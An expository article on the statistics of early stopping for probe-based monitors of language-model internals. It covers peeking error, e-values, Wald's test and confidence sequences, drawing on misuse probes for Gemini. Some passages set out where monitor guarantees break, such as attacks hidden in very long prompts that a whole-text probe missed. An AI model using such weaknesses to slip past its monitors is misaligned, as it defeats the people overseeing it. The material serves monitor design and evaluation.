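# Early stopping and confidence bounds for continuous monitoring of model internals

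## Three places where a monitor can stop early, and the error that repeated checking adds

Continuous monitoring of model internals means reading the numbers a neural network computes while it handles a request, and using them to decide whether something is wrong with the request or the answer. Google, for example, runs such monitors on its Gemini language models to detect misuse. Early stopping means ending a check once the evidence looks clear, before all the data are in. It saves money and can cut off a harmful answer before the model finishes writing it. It also changes how often the monitor is wrong, a problem medical statisticians worked on decades before language models existed.

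### A probe for cyber misuse

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One run of the model over an input is called a forward pass. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to score the text for one property, such as harmful intent.

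Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect people who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The task is awkward because a request to review code for vulnerabilities looks much like a request to exploit them. The simplest of their probes takes the activations $x_j$ of each token at one middle layer, multiplies them by a learned set of weights $w$, and averages the result over all $n$ tokens:

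$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing the answer. A monitor consists of the probe, the threshold and the rule for what happens next.

Probes add little computation because the served model has already computed the activations, so only the small classifier has to be run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of serving. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the difference at a factor of about a million. The ratio depends heavily on which models one compares.

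A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of safe cases on which it raises an alarm at any time. Its missed detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that it fails to flag, and its power is one minus the missed detection rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their later experiments raised false alarms on 0.7% of short everyday requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks, so its power on those attacks was about 91%. Lowering the threshold would raise both the power and the false alarm rate.

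The false alarm rate usually matters more than it seems, because misuse is rare. If a million short requests include 100 attacks, then at the rates just given the monitor would flag about 91 of the attacks and about 7,000 innocent requests. This is why Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting their thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues, who looked for high-stakes conversations, held the false alarm rate at 1%. Their best probe had a power of about 43%, and the best language model they tried had about 55%. They concluded that neither was good enough to act on users directly, and that a probe serves better as a first filter.

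A monitor that runs while text is still arriving is also measured by its detection delay, which is how much of the output or stream passes before a correct alarm. A monitor with excellent power can still prevent very little if its alarms come at the last sentence.

### What there is to stop

In a sampling audit, reviewers label a random sample of flagged conversations to estimate how often a deployed probe's alarms are wrong, since nobody can read them all. Each label requires a human judgement, and in a specialist field the reviewer must be a specialist. For example, cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts for Kramár and colleagues. A second language model can do the reviewing instead, with one call per observation. If the audit tests a model on new inputs instead of reading old records, each observation also requires at least one forward pass. Stopping early avoids the remaining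 labels and runs.

The tradeoffs are different for a running monitor, which checks a single output repeatedly while the model is still writing it. With a probe, each new observation takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the next token's activations anyway. Ending the monitoring early would therefore save almost nothing and leave the rest of the output unwatched. The benefit comes from raising an alarm early, which saves the computation needed for the rest of the answer and prevents any harm it would have done.

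A monitor can also stop early while computing a single decision. A cascade is a series of checks, each needing more compute than the last, in which later checks run only if earlier ones are inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold counted as safe, those above the upper one counted as misuse, and a second language model classified the rest. In this setup, taking one more observation means making a full call to the second model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role, the cascade passed on about 8% of cases and had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide enough that the ordering is uncertain.

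### Why a favourable interval is a bad moment to stop

Take the audit first, since the statistics are simplest there. Reviewers label $n$ alarms and find that a share $\hat p$ of them are false. The textbook 95% confidence interval for the true share is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 40 false alarms among 400, that gives a range from 7.1% to 12.9%. The 95% is a property of the procedure, meaning that if many auditors each fixed $n$ in advance and computed the interval once, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, stress that the guarantee holds only if the auditor follows this fixed plan.

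Now suppose that the operator tolerates a share of 10%, recomputes the interval after every batch of labels, and stops as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of 10%. Engineers retrain the probe if the interval lies above 10% and leave it as it is if the interval lies below. If the true share is exactly 10%, any interval that excludes 10% is wrong, which happens at any one batch with a chance of about 5%. The chance of a wrong verdict over the whole audit is higher, because one unlucky batch is enough to end it before the operator collects the later labels that would have pulled the estimate back.

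Excluding 10% from a 95% interval is equivalent to using a test at the 5% level to reject the null hypothesis that the share is 10%, so if one is unreliable, the other is too. A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to reject. For a running monitor, it is usually that the output is safe. Statisticians use the term "peeking" for repeatedly checking a test or interval built for one fixed sample size and stopping when the result looks favourable.

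Five independent looks, each at the 5% level, would give at least one false positive in 23% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵). Each look includes all the data from the looks before it, so the looks are not independent and the real figure is lower. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated it in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the following false positive rates for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, along with the stricter level that each look must use to bring the total back to 5%.

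| Looks at a 5% test | Chance of at least one false positive | Level per look that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 50 | 32% | |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| no limit | 100% | |

Other sources mostly agree. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1976) gives an error rate of roughly 15% for five looks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports McPherson's own figure for ten looks as nearly 20%. For a hundred looks, Patra and Jha simulated a study with two groups and got 37.6%, against 2.2% for a procedure based on e-values, a measure of evidence designed for repeated checking. The exception is *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*,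 the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting medical trials. It gives 19% for five looks, which is probably a slip, since that is the figure for ten.

The last row of the table is correct, although it looks absurd. A test statistic measures how far the estimate lies from the null value, in units of its standard error. It keeps fluctuating as data accumulate, and given unlimited time it will cross any fixed threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments that compare two versions of a product, makes the same point about companies that watch their results continuously. The error rate rises slowly, though, and going from a hundred looks to a thousand adds only 16 percentage points.

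The stricter levels in the right-hand column do fix the problem, but they also make it harder to reach a conclusion, as Pocock shows with an actual trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. That difference is significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at 1.58%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. The stricter levels also require the investigators to decide in advance how many times they will check the data. A trial committee that meets twice a year can do this, but there may be no sensible number to choose for a monitor on live traffic.

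### Two hundred looks at a leaderboard

The most direct recent measurement of peeking in AI evaluation concerns leaderboards, which rank models by their average score on a shared set of test questions. People check the standings as scores arrive, and because evaluation is expensive, they often stop when the order seems settled. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated this with six models of exactly equal accuracy, about 60%, answering 2,000 questions. They checked the standings at 200 equally spaced points and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. They counted a run as wrong if the report at any of those points listed one model as better than another.

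The fixed-sample methods compared all pairs of models, with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and were set to an error rate of 5%. With repeated looks, McNemar's test was wrong in 30% of runs and the paired z-test in 51%. Khosravi and Huo's own test was wrong in 1.6%. It is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee holds whenever, and for whatever reason, sampling stops. With a single planned look, the same two fixed-sample methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6%, both below the 5% target, so the repeated looks caused the excess error.

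Six exact ties are the hardest case, and the effect shrinks quickly in easier ones. With no exact ties but some gaps of 0.4 percentage points, the fixed-sample error rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%. On real results from the twenty best models of a public leaderboard, most of which do differ, the monitored fixed-sample methods made a false statement in at most 4% of the random question orders, excluding one benchmark where McNemar's test did not suit the scoring. Repeated checking is risky when the true value is at or near the boundary being tested, as in an audit where the false alarm share is close to the tolerated limit.

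The anytime-valid test gave up little power. In a simulation with two tied pairs, it had confirmed an average of 12.79 of the 13 true differences after 2,000 questions, against 12.98 for fixed-sample methods that were applied only once. The gap is larger early in an evaluation. A quarter of the way through the real benchmarks, the fixed-sample methods were ahead by up to eight percentage points. But the anytime-valid test lets an evaluation stop early without invalidating the result. Khosravi and Huo tested whether each of twenty simulated models belonged in the top three. Dropping each model as soon as its result was clear used 22% of a full evaluation, while waiting to stop all of them together used 84%. For 395 real models on MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, dropping models individually used only 6.2%, because most of them were far from third place.

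None of these experiments involved activations, but the stopping rule inflates the error rate regardless of what produced the numbers, so the same inflation occurs in an audit of a probe. The values in Pocock's table apply less clearly to a running monitor, because they assume independent observations and neighbouring tokens are strongly related.

Some results from Kramár and colleagues come closer to that case. They tested two kinds of linear probe, one that averages its score over the whole text and one that keeps a running average weighted towards recent tokens and takes its highest value. Taking the highest value is equivalent to raising an alarm the first time the running average crosses the threshold. On short ordinary requests, the false alarm rate was 1.05% for the whole-text probe and 1.01% for the running probe. On ordinary coding requests padded with other code to an average of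 over 900,000 tokens, the rates were 0.5% and 13.55%. However, the whole-text probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while the running probe missed under 2%.

The jump from 1% to 13.55% is what we would expect if each additional stretch of harmless text gives the score another chance to cross the threshold. But the comparison was not a controlled test of repeated checking, because the long prompts also differed from the short ones in content and the thresholds were set using only short text. A more complex probe, which takes the highest of many ten-token averages, stayed at 1.23% on the same long prompts, so long text does not cause this problem for every monitor that checks repeatedly.

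The error of a two-stage cascade is easier to control, because the cascade checks the data at most twice and its operator can measure the error of the whole procedure on labelled examples. An audit that runs until the answer seems clear and a monitor on a conversation of unknown length have no such limit. For all three, the evidence must show whether a monitor can stop when the data look decisive and still keep its stated false alarm rate and its power, and how many labels, model calls or tokens of harmful output stopping early saves.

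## Tests that stay valid when checked after every observation

The stricter levels in Pocock's table work only if someone fixes the number of looks in advance. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) described a test that an inspector can apply after every observation, without fixing that number. The inspector keeps a running ratio of the data's probabilities under two rival hypotheses and stops when the ratio becomes very large or very small. Later statisticians extended the idea well beyond Wald's setting, and the simplest explanation of why it works uses betting.

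### Evidence as a bettor's capital

Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of the conversations in a misuse campaign. The null hypothesis is that the traffic is ordinary. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes testing such a hypothesis by betting against it. A sceptic buys a payoff for its expected value under the null hypothesis, so the bet is fair if the hypothesis is true. The factor by which the sceptic's money grows measures the evidence against the hypothesis. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

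Here the sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on each record in turn. Every unit staked returns 5 if the probe flags the record and 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, if it does not. On ordinary traffic the expected return is

$$0.01\times 5 \;+\; 0.99\times\frac{0.95}{0.99} \;=\; 0.05+0.95 \;=\; 1$$

so the bet is fair. After $n$ records, $k$ of them flagged, the capital is

$$M_n = 5^{k}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}$$

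This is also the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed flags in a campaign divided by their probability in ordinary traffic. Shafer shows more generally that any fair bet that cannot lose more than the stake is a likelihood ratio between some alternative hypothesis and the null.

The sceptic could choose other fair bets. Shafer follows a 1956 argument by John Kelly that, because successive returns multiply, a repeat bettor should maximise the expected logarithm of the return rather than the expected return. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, illustrate the difference with a bet that returns four times the stake or nothing, with equal chances. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected capital, but eventually a loss takes all of it. If the sceptic instead stakes a third of the capital each time, a win doubles the capital and a loss removes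 a third of it, so the capital grows in the long run. When the alternative is fully specified, the likelihood ratio is the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of the return.

The return on one record is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running capital $M_n$ is a test martingale, which means it starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected next value equal to its current value, given everything seen so far. The broader term e-process covers any running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every possible stopping time.

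The broader notion matters when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. The same bet still works in easy cases, such as the null that the probe flags at most 1% of records, because the sceptic's expected return is below 1 at any lower rate. For harder cases, Ramdas and Wang describe an e-process in which the sceptic plays a separate game against each distribution that the null allows, all at once, and counts only the smallest capital. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, proved that e-values exist for completely general testing problems, including those where both hypotheses cover many distributions.

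### Why the capital rarely reaches 100

Let the monitor raise an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, for example 100 for $\alpha$ = 1%. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that on ordinary traffic this happens with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the sceptic stops betting when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $n$ records if it has not done so by then. Every bet is fair and the decision to stop never uses future records, so the expected final capital is still 1. The capital is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever it has reached that level. Therefore

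$$1 \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{final capital}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\times \Pr\!\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\le n\right)$$

and the probability on the right is at most $\alpha$. Since $n$ does not appear in the bound, the same limit holds with no end date.

The capital tends to shrink on ordinary traffic, whereas the test statistic behind Pocock's table eventually crosses any fixed threshold. The capital's logarithm falls by about 0.025 per record on average, so very little risk of a false alarm remains after a few hundred records. In this example the true probability of a false alarm is just under 0.6%, rather than 1%, because the alarm always comes on a flagged record, which multiplies the capital by 5 and can take it well past 100.

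A capital of 100 is a stricter standard than a conventional test at the 1% level. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) applies an old rule of thumb that a p-value of 1% is roughly equivalent to a betting score of 10. (A p-value is the smallest significance level at which the data would reject the null hypothesis.) Equating a p-value of 1% with a score of 100 exaggerates the evidence because, as Ramdas and Wang explain, the reciprocal of a p-value is the return on the best bet someone could have picked after seeing the outcome.

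### How many records the example needs

In a campaign, the logarithm of the capital rises on average by

$$0.05\ln 5 + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.0413$$

per record. An alarm at 100 requires a total rise of $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, and 4.61/0.0413 gives about 112 records. This simple division ignores the overshoot on the last flag, and including it raises the average to about 126.

So far the monitor can only raise an alarm or continue. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds a lower boundary, here 1/20. When the capital $M_n$ falls to that level, the monitor accepts the null hypothesis and clears the traffic. Ville's argument also works in reverse, since in a campaign $1/M_n$ is the capital of someone making fair bets against the campaign hypothesis. That capital reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so the test has a power of at least 95%. On ordinary traffic, $\ln M_n$ has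 to fall by $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, which takes about 121 records at 0.0247 per record.

A fixed-sample test with a 1% false alarm rate and 95% power needs 234 records by the exact binomial calculation, with an alarm if the probe flags seven or more. The usual normal approximation gives about 218, which is too low because flags are rare and their distribution is lopsided. The table compares this test with Wald's, using both boundaries and allowing for overshoot. The averages for Wald's test are approximate.

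| Share of records flagged | Average records, Wald's test | Chance of an alarm, Wald's test | Chance of an alarm, fixed test of 234 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary traffic) | 120 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 235 | 37% | 37% |
| 5% (the expected campaign) | 116 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 44 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Wald's test needs about half as many records if either hypothesis is right, and fewer than a fifth as many if the campaign is twice as intense as expected. It saves no records at a flag rate of 2.5%, where the capital tends neither to rise nor to fall. These are averages, and individual runs can last much longer than 234 records, so an operator who pays for each label may prefer a fixed budget.

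Ramdas and Wang found the same pattern when they simulated tests of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with both error rates set at 5%. The best fixed-sample test needed 280 tosses. Wald's test needed an average of 138 at 50% heads and 139 at 60%. The average was 76 at 65% heads and 235 at 55%, halfway between the hypotheses. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that for independent observations and two fully specified hypotheses, no other test with error rates as low has a smaller average sample under either hypothesis.

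Wald's test can use fewer records on average than a fixed-sample test, even though it allows unlimited looks and applies a much stricter standard at each one. Seven flags in 234 records give a likelihood ratio of only 6.7, which is enough for the fixed-sample test but far short of the 100 that Wald's test requires. However, the fixed-sample test has to be large enough for unlucky samples, and it uses the same number of records in every case. Wald's test ends the clear cases early, which saves more records than the stricter standard adds.

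Audits gain the most from these tests when each observation is expensive and failures are large. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, built e-processes for auditors who look for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs below a target. The auditor can use earlier results to choose the next group and can stop at any time. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But if an auditor finds nothing, the test can only reject the claim that this auditor's strategy will find a failure. To conclude that the system has no such weakness, the auditor must also assume that the strategy would eventually have found one.

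### What can break the guarantee

The proof requires each factor to have an expected value of at most one on harmless traffic, given everything before it, but the guessed campaign rate can be wrong. If the sceptic bets on a rate of 5% and the real rate is 3%, the test loses power but its false alarm guarantee still holds. The sceptic can also revise the guess as records come in, as long as each bet is fixed before the next record arrives.

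An error in the ordinary flag rate is more serious. If the probe flags 2.5% of harmless records, the expected factor is 0.025 × 5 + 0.975 × 0.96, or about 1.06. The bets then favour the sceptic, and a monitor without a lower boundary is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. At the 13.55% that the running probe of Kramár and colleagues reached on very long harmless requests, the capital would grow by an average factor of 1.5 per record. An operator can guard against this by assuming a higher ordinary rate, but that slows detection. If the null hypothesis allows flags on up to 2% of records instead of 1%, each flag multiplies the capital by only 2.5, and the same division as before gives a detection time of 283 records instead of 112.

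Dependence between observations causes similar trouble. Suppose someone applies the example to tokens instead of records, and the probe flags three adjacent tokens of a harmless phrase, say in a question about how a historical computer virus spread. Multiplying the three factors as if the tokens were independent gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which triggers an immediate alarm. If tokens were independent, the chance of three flags in a row at a given place would be one in a million. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and their activations are similar. If the token after a flagged one has an 80% chance of a flag on harmless text, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%, which is 6,400 times higher. The expected factor after a flag is then about 4.2 instead of 1.

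The correct factor for each observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, both given the earlier observations. If a flag follows a flag 80% of the time on harmless text and 90% of the time on harmful text, the second flag contributes a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The three flags then give 5 × 1.125 × 1.125, or about 6.3, which is a more sensible measure of the evidence from one phrase. In practice nobody knows these conditional probabilities, and estimating them from data introduces errors. Treating the whole conversation as one observation is often simpler. The calculation with records is then valid again, provided that the conversations are independent of one another, but an alarm can no longer stop a harmful answer halfway through.

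The designer of a watermarking system can remove the dependence between observations. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a language model adds as it chooses each token, using pseudorandom numbers that a secret key can reproduce. In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) test for this signal one token at a time and multiply the evidence. The multiplication is valid because text without the watermark has no connection to the key, so the test statistics for successive tokens are independent however strongly the words depend on one another. A probe has no secret key, so any dependence in the text carries over to its scores.

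The data must also be complete. Ramdas and Wang note that no method based only on the reported data remains valid if someone drops early observations or reports the best of several attempts. Restarting a monitor is a mild version of the same problem. If a monitor clears traffic when the sceptic's stake falls to 1/20 and then resets the stake to 1, each reset adds another chance of a false alarm. In the example, this monitor would raise a false alarm about once in 20,000 harmless records. The guarantees for change-detection methods, which look for the moment when traffic turns from ordinary to harmful, are stated in terms of such restarts.

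Not every e-value allows early stopping. *Safe Testing* is mainly about optional continuation, in which researchers look at the results of earlier studies before deciding whether to run another. For example, if an audit ends with a capital of 30, a second team can label new records and multiply its result by 30. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) explains that only some types of e-value stay valid when a single stream is stopped in the middle. It also warns against e-values that maximise power at one chosen sample size, because these can be zero, and the product then stays at zero whatever the later evidence.

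### Many monitors at once

A provider will usually run several probes, or the same probe on many accounts, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false rejection (Valentin, 2026, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten monitors and a joint false alarm rate of 1%, each monitor would need a capital of 1,000 to raise an alarm, instead of 100.

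With sequential monitors, the average detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, because the capital grows exponentially during a campaign. In the example, each tenfold increase in the threshold adds about 56 records to the delay. With the simple division, detection would take about 167 records on average for ten monitors and about 279 for a thousand.

Shafer explains the correction in terms of money. A researcher who tries 20 factors at the 5% level has in effect bet one dollar on each. If 19 bets lose and the last pays 20 dollars, the researcher has only broken even. This also suggests a better method for several probes that test the same null hypothesis on the same traffic, which is to divide the sceptic's initial capital equally among them. The total at any time is then the average of their e-values. An average of e-values is always an e-value, even if the probes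 are dependent, whereas a product is generally valid only if they are independent or each is a fair bet given the earlier ones. If one of ten probes reaches 1,000, the average is at least 100, so averaging never raises the alarm later than Bonferroni, and it raises the alarm sooner if several probes respond together. For continuous monitoring, each probe's bets must be fair given the past of all the probes, because the decision to stop depends on all of them.

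A high average shows that something is wrong but not which monitor detected it. Ramdas and Wang describe a procedure that flags individual monitors and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below $\alpha$. It flags a monitor only if every group that includes it has an average e-value of at least $1/\alpha$. Suppose that three monitors on different accounts have e-values of 250, 220 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 1%. A Bonferroni correction would require an e-value of 300, so it would flag none of them. The first two monitors have their lowest group averages when each is paired with the third, at 125.5 and 110.5. Both averages are above 100, so the procedure flags both monitors.

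With thousands of accounts, requiring that no alarm be false may be too strict. If reviewers check every alarm, a provider may accept a small share of false ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The e-BH procedure, which adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg method to e-values, keeps this rate at or below $\alpha$. It ranks the e-values of the $K$ monitors from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$, and raises an alarm for the top $k$ monitors.

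For example, suppose there are 1,000 accounts and the permitted share of false alarms is 10%. If only one account looks suspicious, it needs an e-value of 10,000 to trigger an alarm, the same as under Bonferroni. If 50 accounts have e-values of 200 or more, all 50 trigger alarms, because 1,000/(0.1 × 50) = 200. Ramdas and Wang prove that on average at most a tenth of the alarms will be false under any dependence between the e-values, which is useful because accounts in a coordinated campaign are unlikely to be independent.

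### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Many Bayesian statisticians think early stopping is a problem only if you use the wrong kind of statistics. In their approach, an observer starts with prior odds that a campaign is under way and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. Because the decision to stop depends only on the data already seen, its probability given those data is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio. The same data therefore give the same posterior odds whether the observer fixed the sample size in advance or decided when to stop along the way.

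An example from Ramdas and Wang shows why such tests are useful. Eight tosses of a coin give two heads, a tail and then five heads. The p-value against a fair coin is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but 0.078 if the plan was to continue until five heads came in a row. Someone who finds the data in an old file may have no way to learn which plan was used. The likelihood ratio for a coin with 80% heads against a fair one is 10.7 under either plan.

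The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that an alarm is right, which a false alarm rate does not. Suppose that one stream in a thousand contains a campaign. When the capital is 100, the posterior odds are about 1 to 10, so the probability of a campaign is only 9%. Even odds would require a capital of about 1,000. Ville's inequality still holds, but it does not account for how rare campaigns are.

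Frequentists reply that the Bayesian result is only as good as the prior. With normally distributed data and a flat prior, which treats all values of the mean as equally plausible, the Bayesian 95% interval is identical to the textbook confidence interval. With enough looks, it is therefore certain to exclude zero even if the true mean is zero. A Bayesian can answer that the flat prior gives a mean of exactly zero no probability, and that anyone who thinks the mean could be exactly zero should use a different prior. This is a fair answer for someone who trusts the prior, but a regulator or outside auditor may have no reason to trust the audited company's prior, and may want a guarantee that holds for every kind of harmless traffic.

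When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, the Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of evidence, is also an e-value. It may not be one when the null covers several possibilities. Suppose the harmless flag rate is either 1% or 3%, and the analyst gives each a prior probability of one half. On the first record, the Bayes factor for a 5% campaign is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 for a flag and 0.95/0.98 for no flag. Its expected value is 0.985 if the true rate is 1% and 1.015 if it is 3%. These average to exactly 1 over the prior, but the bet favours the sceptic at the 3% rate. This Bayes factor is therefore not an e-value, because an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 at both rates.

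Both approaches can also be used in the same decision. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a drug developer who runs trials one after another and a regulator who decides whether to approve the drug. The developer uses Bayesian beliefs to decide how large the next trial should be and when to give up. The regulator multiplies the e-values from the trials and approves the drug only if the result reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The bound on the probability of approving an ineffective drug holds whatever the developer believes. In simulations based on antibiotic development, this arrangement, combined with a subsidy for successful developers, raised the estimated benefit to society by more than 35% over a protocol without sequential trials. A company auditing its own monitor could do the same, letting its engineers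 use their beliefs to decide when to stop paying for labels while an outside party judges the evidence from those labels against a fixed threshold.

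## Confidence bounds that stay valid at every sample size

A sequential test gives a verdict, such as whether traffic is ordinary or part of a misuse campaign. An auditor often needs a number instead, such as the share of a probe's alarms that are false or how often a model behaves harmfully, and must decide when the estimate is good enough to stop paying for labels. *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees* (Macke, Aliakbarpour and colleagues, 2020) lists several stopping rules, including stopping when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, when the error is small relative to the estimate, or when the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold. The first two rules suit a number that will be published, and the threshold rule suits a decision such as whether to retrain a probe.

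An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value $\theta$ with a probability of 95% at any one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ with a stronger property:

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the difference is that "for every $n$" is now inside the probability statement. If a thousand auditors each ran a 95% confidence sequence for as long as they liked, at least about 950 of them would never see an interval that missed the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this guarantee is equivalent to 95% coverage at any time the auditor picks, even in hindsight. An auditor can therefore report the most striking interval from a finished audit. The auditor can also keep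 only the values that every interval so far has contained, which tightens the bounds without reducing coverage.

### Spending the error probability over time

Suppose each record gets a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct one. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives an interval for the true mean that is valid at any fixed sample size and for any distribution of such scores:

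$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this requires 738 records. The normal-approximation interval needs about 385 when the true share is 50%, the worst case, but its coverage is only approximate.

The simplest way to turn Hoeffding's interval into a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error among all the sample sizes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on testing explanations of what happens inside neural networks, gives record $n$ an error probability of

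$$\alpha_n = \frac{6\,\alpha}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The miss probabilities $\alpha_n$ allowed at each record add up to exactly $\alpha$. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed this sum, so it is at most $\alpha$. The interval at record $n$ is Hoeffding's interval with $\alpha_n$ in place of $\alpha$. It takes about 4,170 records to reach a half-width of 0.05, which is 5.7 times as many as the fixed interval needs.

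Most of that increase is unnecessary. The schedule assigns 83% of the error probability to the first three records, when the half-width is above 1, so the interval covers everything from 0 to 1 and cannot miss. By record 4,170, the permitted error probability is about two in a billion. Adding up the chances of a miss also overstates the overall chance of one, because an interval that misses at record 4,000 will probably miss at record 4,001 too.

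One remedy is to check less often. Macke and colleagues, who built a database system that answers queries from samples, divide the error probability among blocks of records instead of individual records. With a check after every 100 records, the same schedule reaches a half-width of 0.05 at 2,100 records. Macke and colleagues also mention an earlier system that lost its guarantee because it kept recomputing intervals built for one fixed sample size.

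### Stitching and mixing

Howard and colleagues avoid most of the waste by grouping the sample sizes into periods that double in length, such as records 1,024 to 2,047. They draw one straight-line limit on the running sum for each period, spend a share of the error probability on each line, and join the lines into a smooth curve. An audit of 1,720 records passes through only 11 such periods, so there are far fewer chances of a miss to add up. Their formula for a 95% confidence sequence, with $\alpha$ = 0.05, is

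$$\hat\theta_n \pm 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\,\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}}$$

The bound applies to 1-sub-Gaussian observations, whose deviations from the mean are, in a precise sense, no more extreme than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the corresponding standard deviation is at most 1/2, so 0.85 replaces 1.7 and the half-width is half as large. The half-width then falls to 0.05 at about 1,720 records.

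The double logarithm in the width is unavoidable if the bounds must hold at every sample size. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average strays from its mean by about that width infinitely often, so no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate. The term grows extremely slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, note that it is only about 5.2 for $10^{80}$ observations, the number of atoms in the universe.

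Howard and colleagues do not recommend the stitched bound in practice unless a user needs its simple form. They prefer mixtures, in which a bettor spreads the initial capital over bets of many sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, spreading it according to a normal distribution gives a half-width of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\left(\frac n4+\rho\right)\ln\frac{n/4+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}}$$

The user chooses $\rho$ to make the interval tightest at a particular sample size. With the best choice, the interval reaches a half-width of 0.05 after about 920 records. The choice does not have to be accurate, since a bound tuned for 100 records reaches the same half-width after about 1,060.

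| Method | Records for a half-width of 0.05 | Valid at |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal interval, worst case | 385 | one planned size, approximately |
| Fixed Hoeffding interval | 738 | one planned size |
| Normal mixture, tuned | 920 | every size |
| Stitched bound | 1,720 | every size |
| Hoeffding with spending, a look every 100 records | 2,100 | every look |
| Hoeffding with spending, a look at every record | 4,170 | every size |

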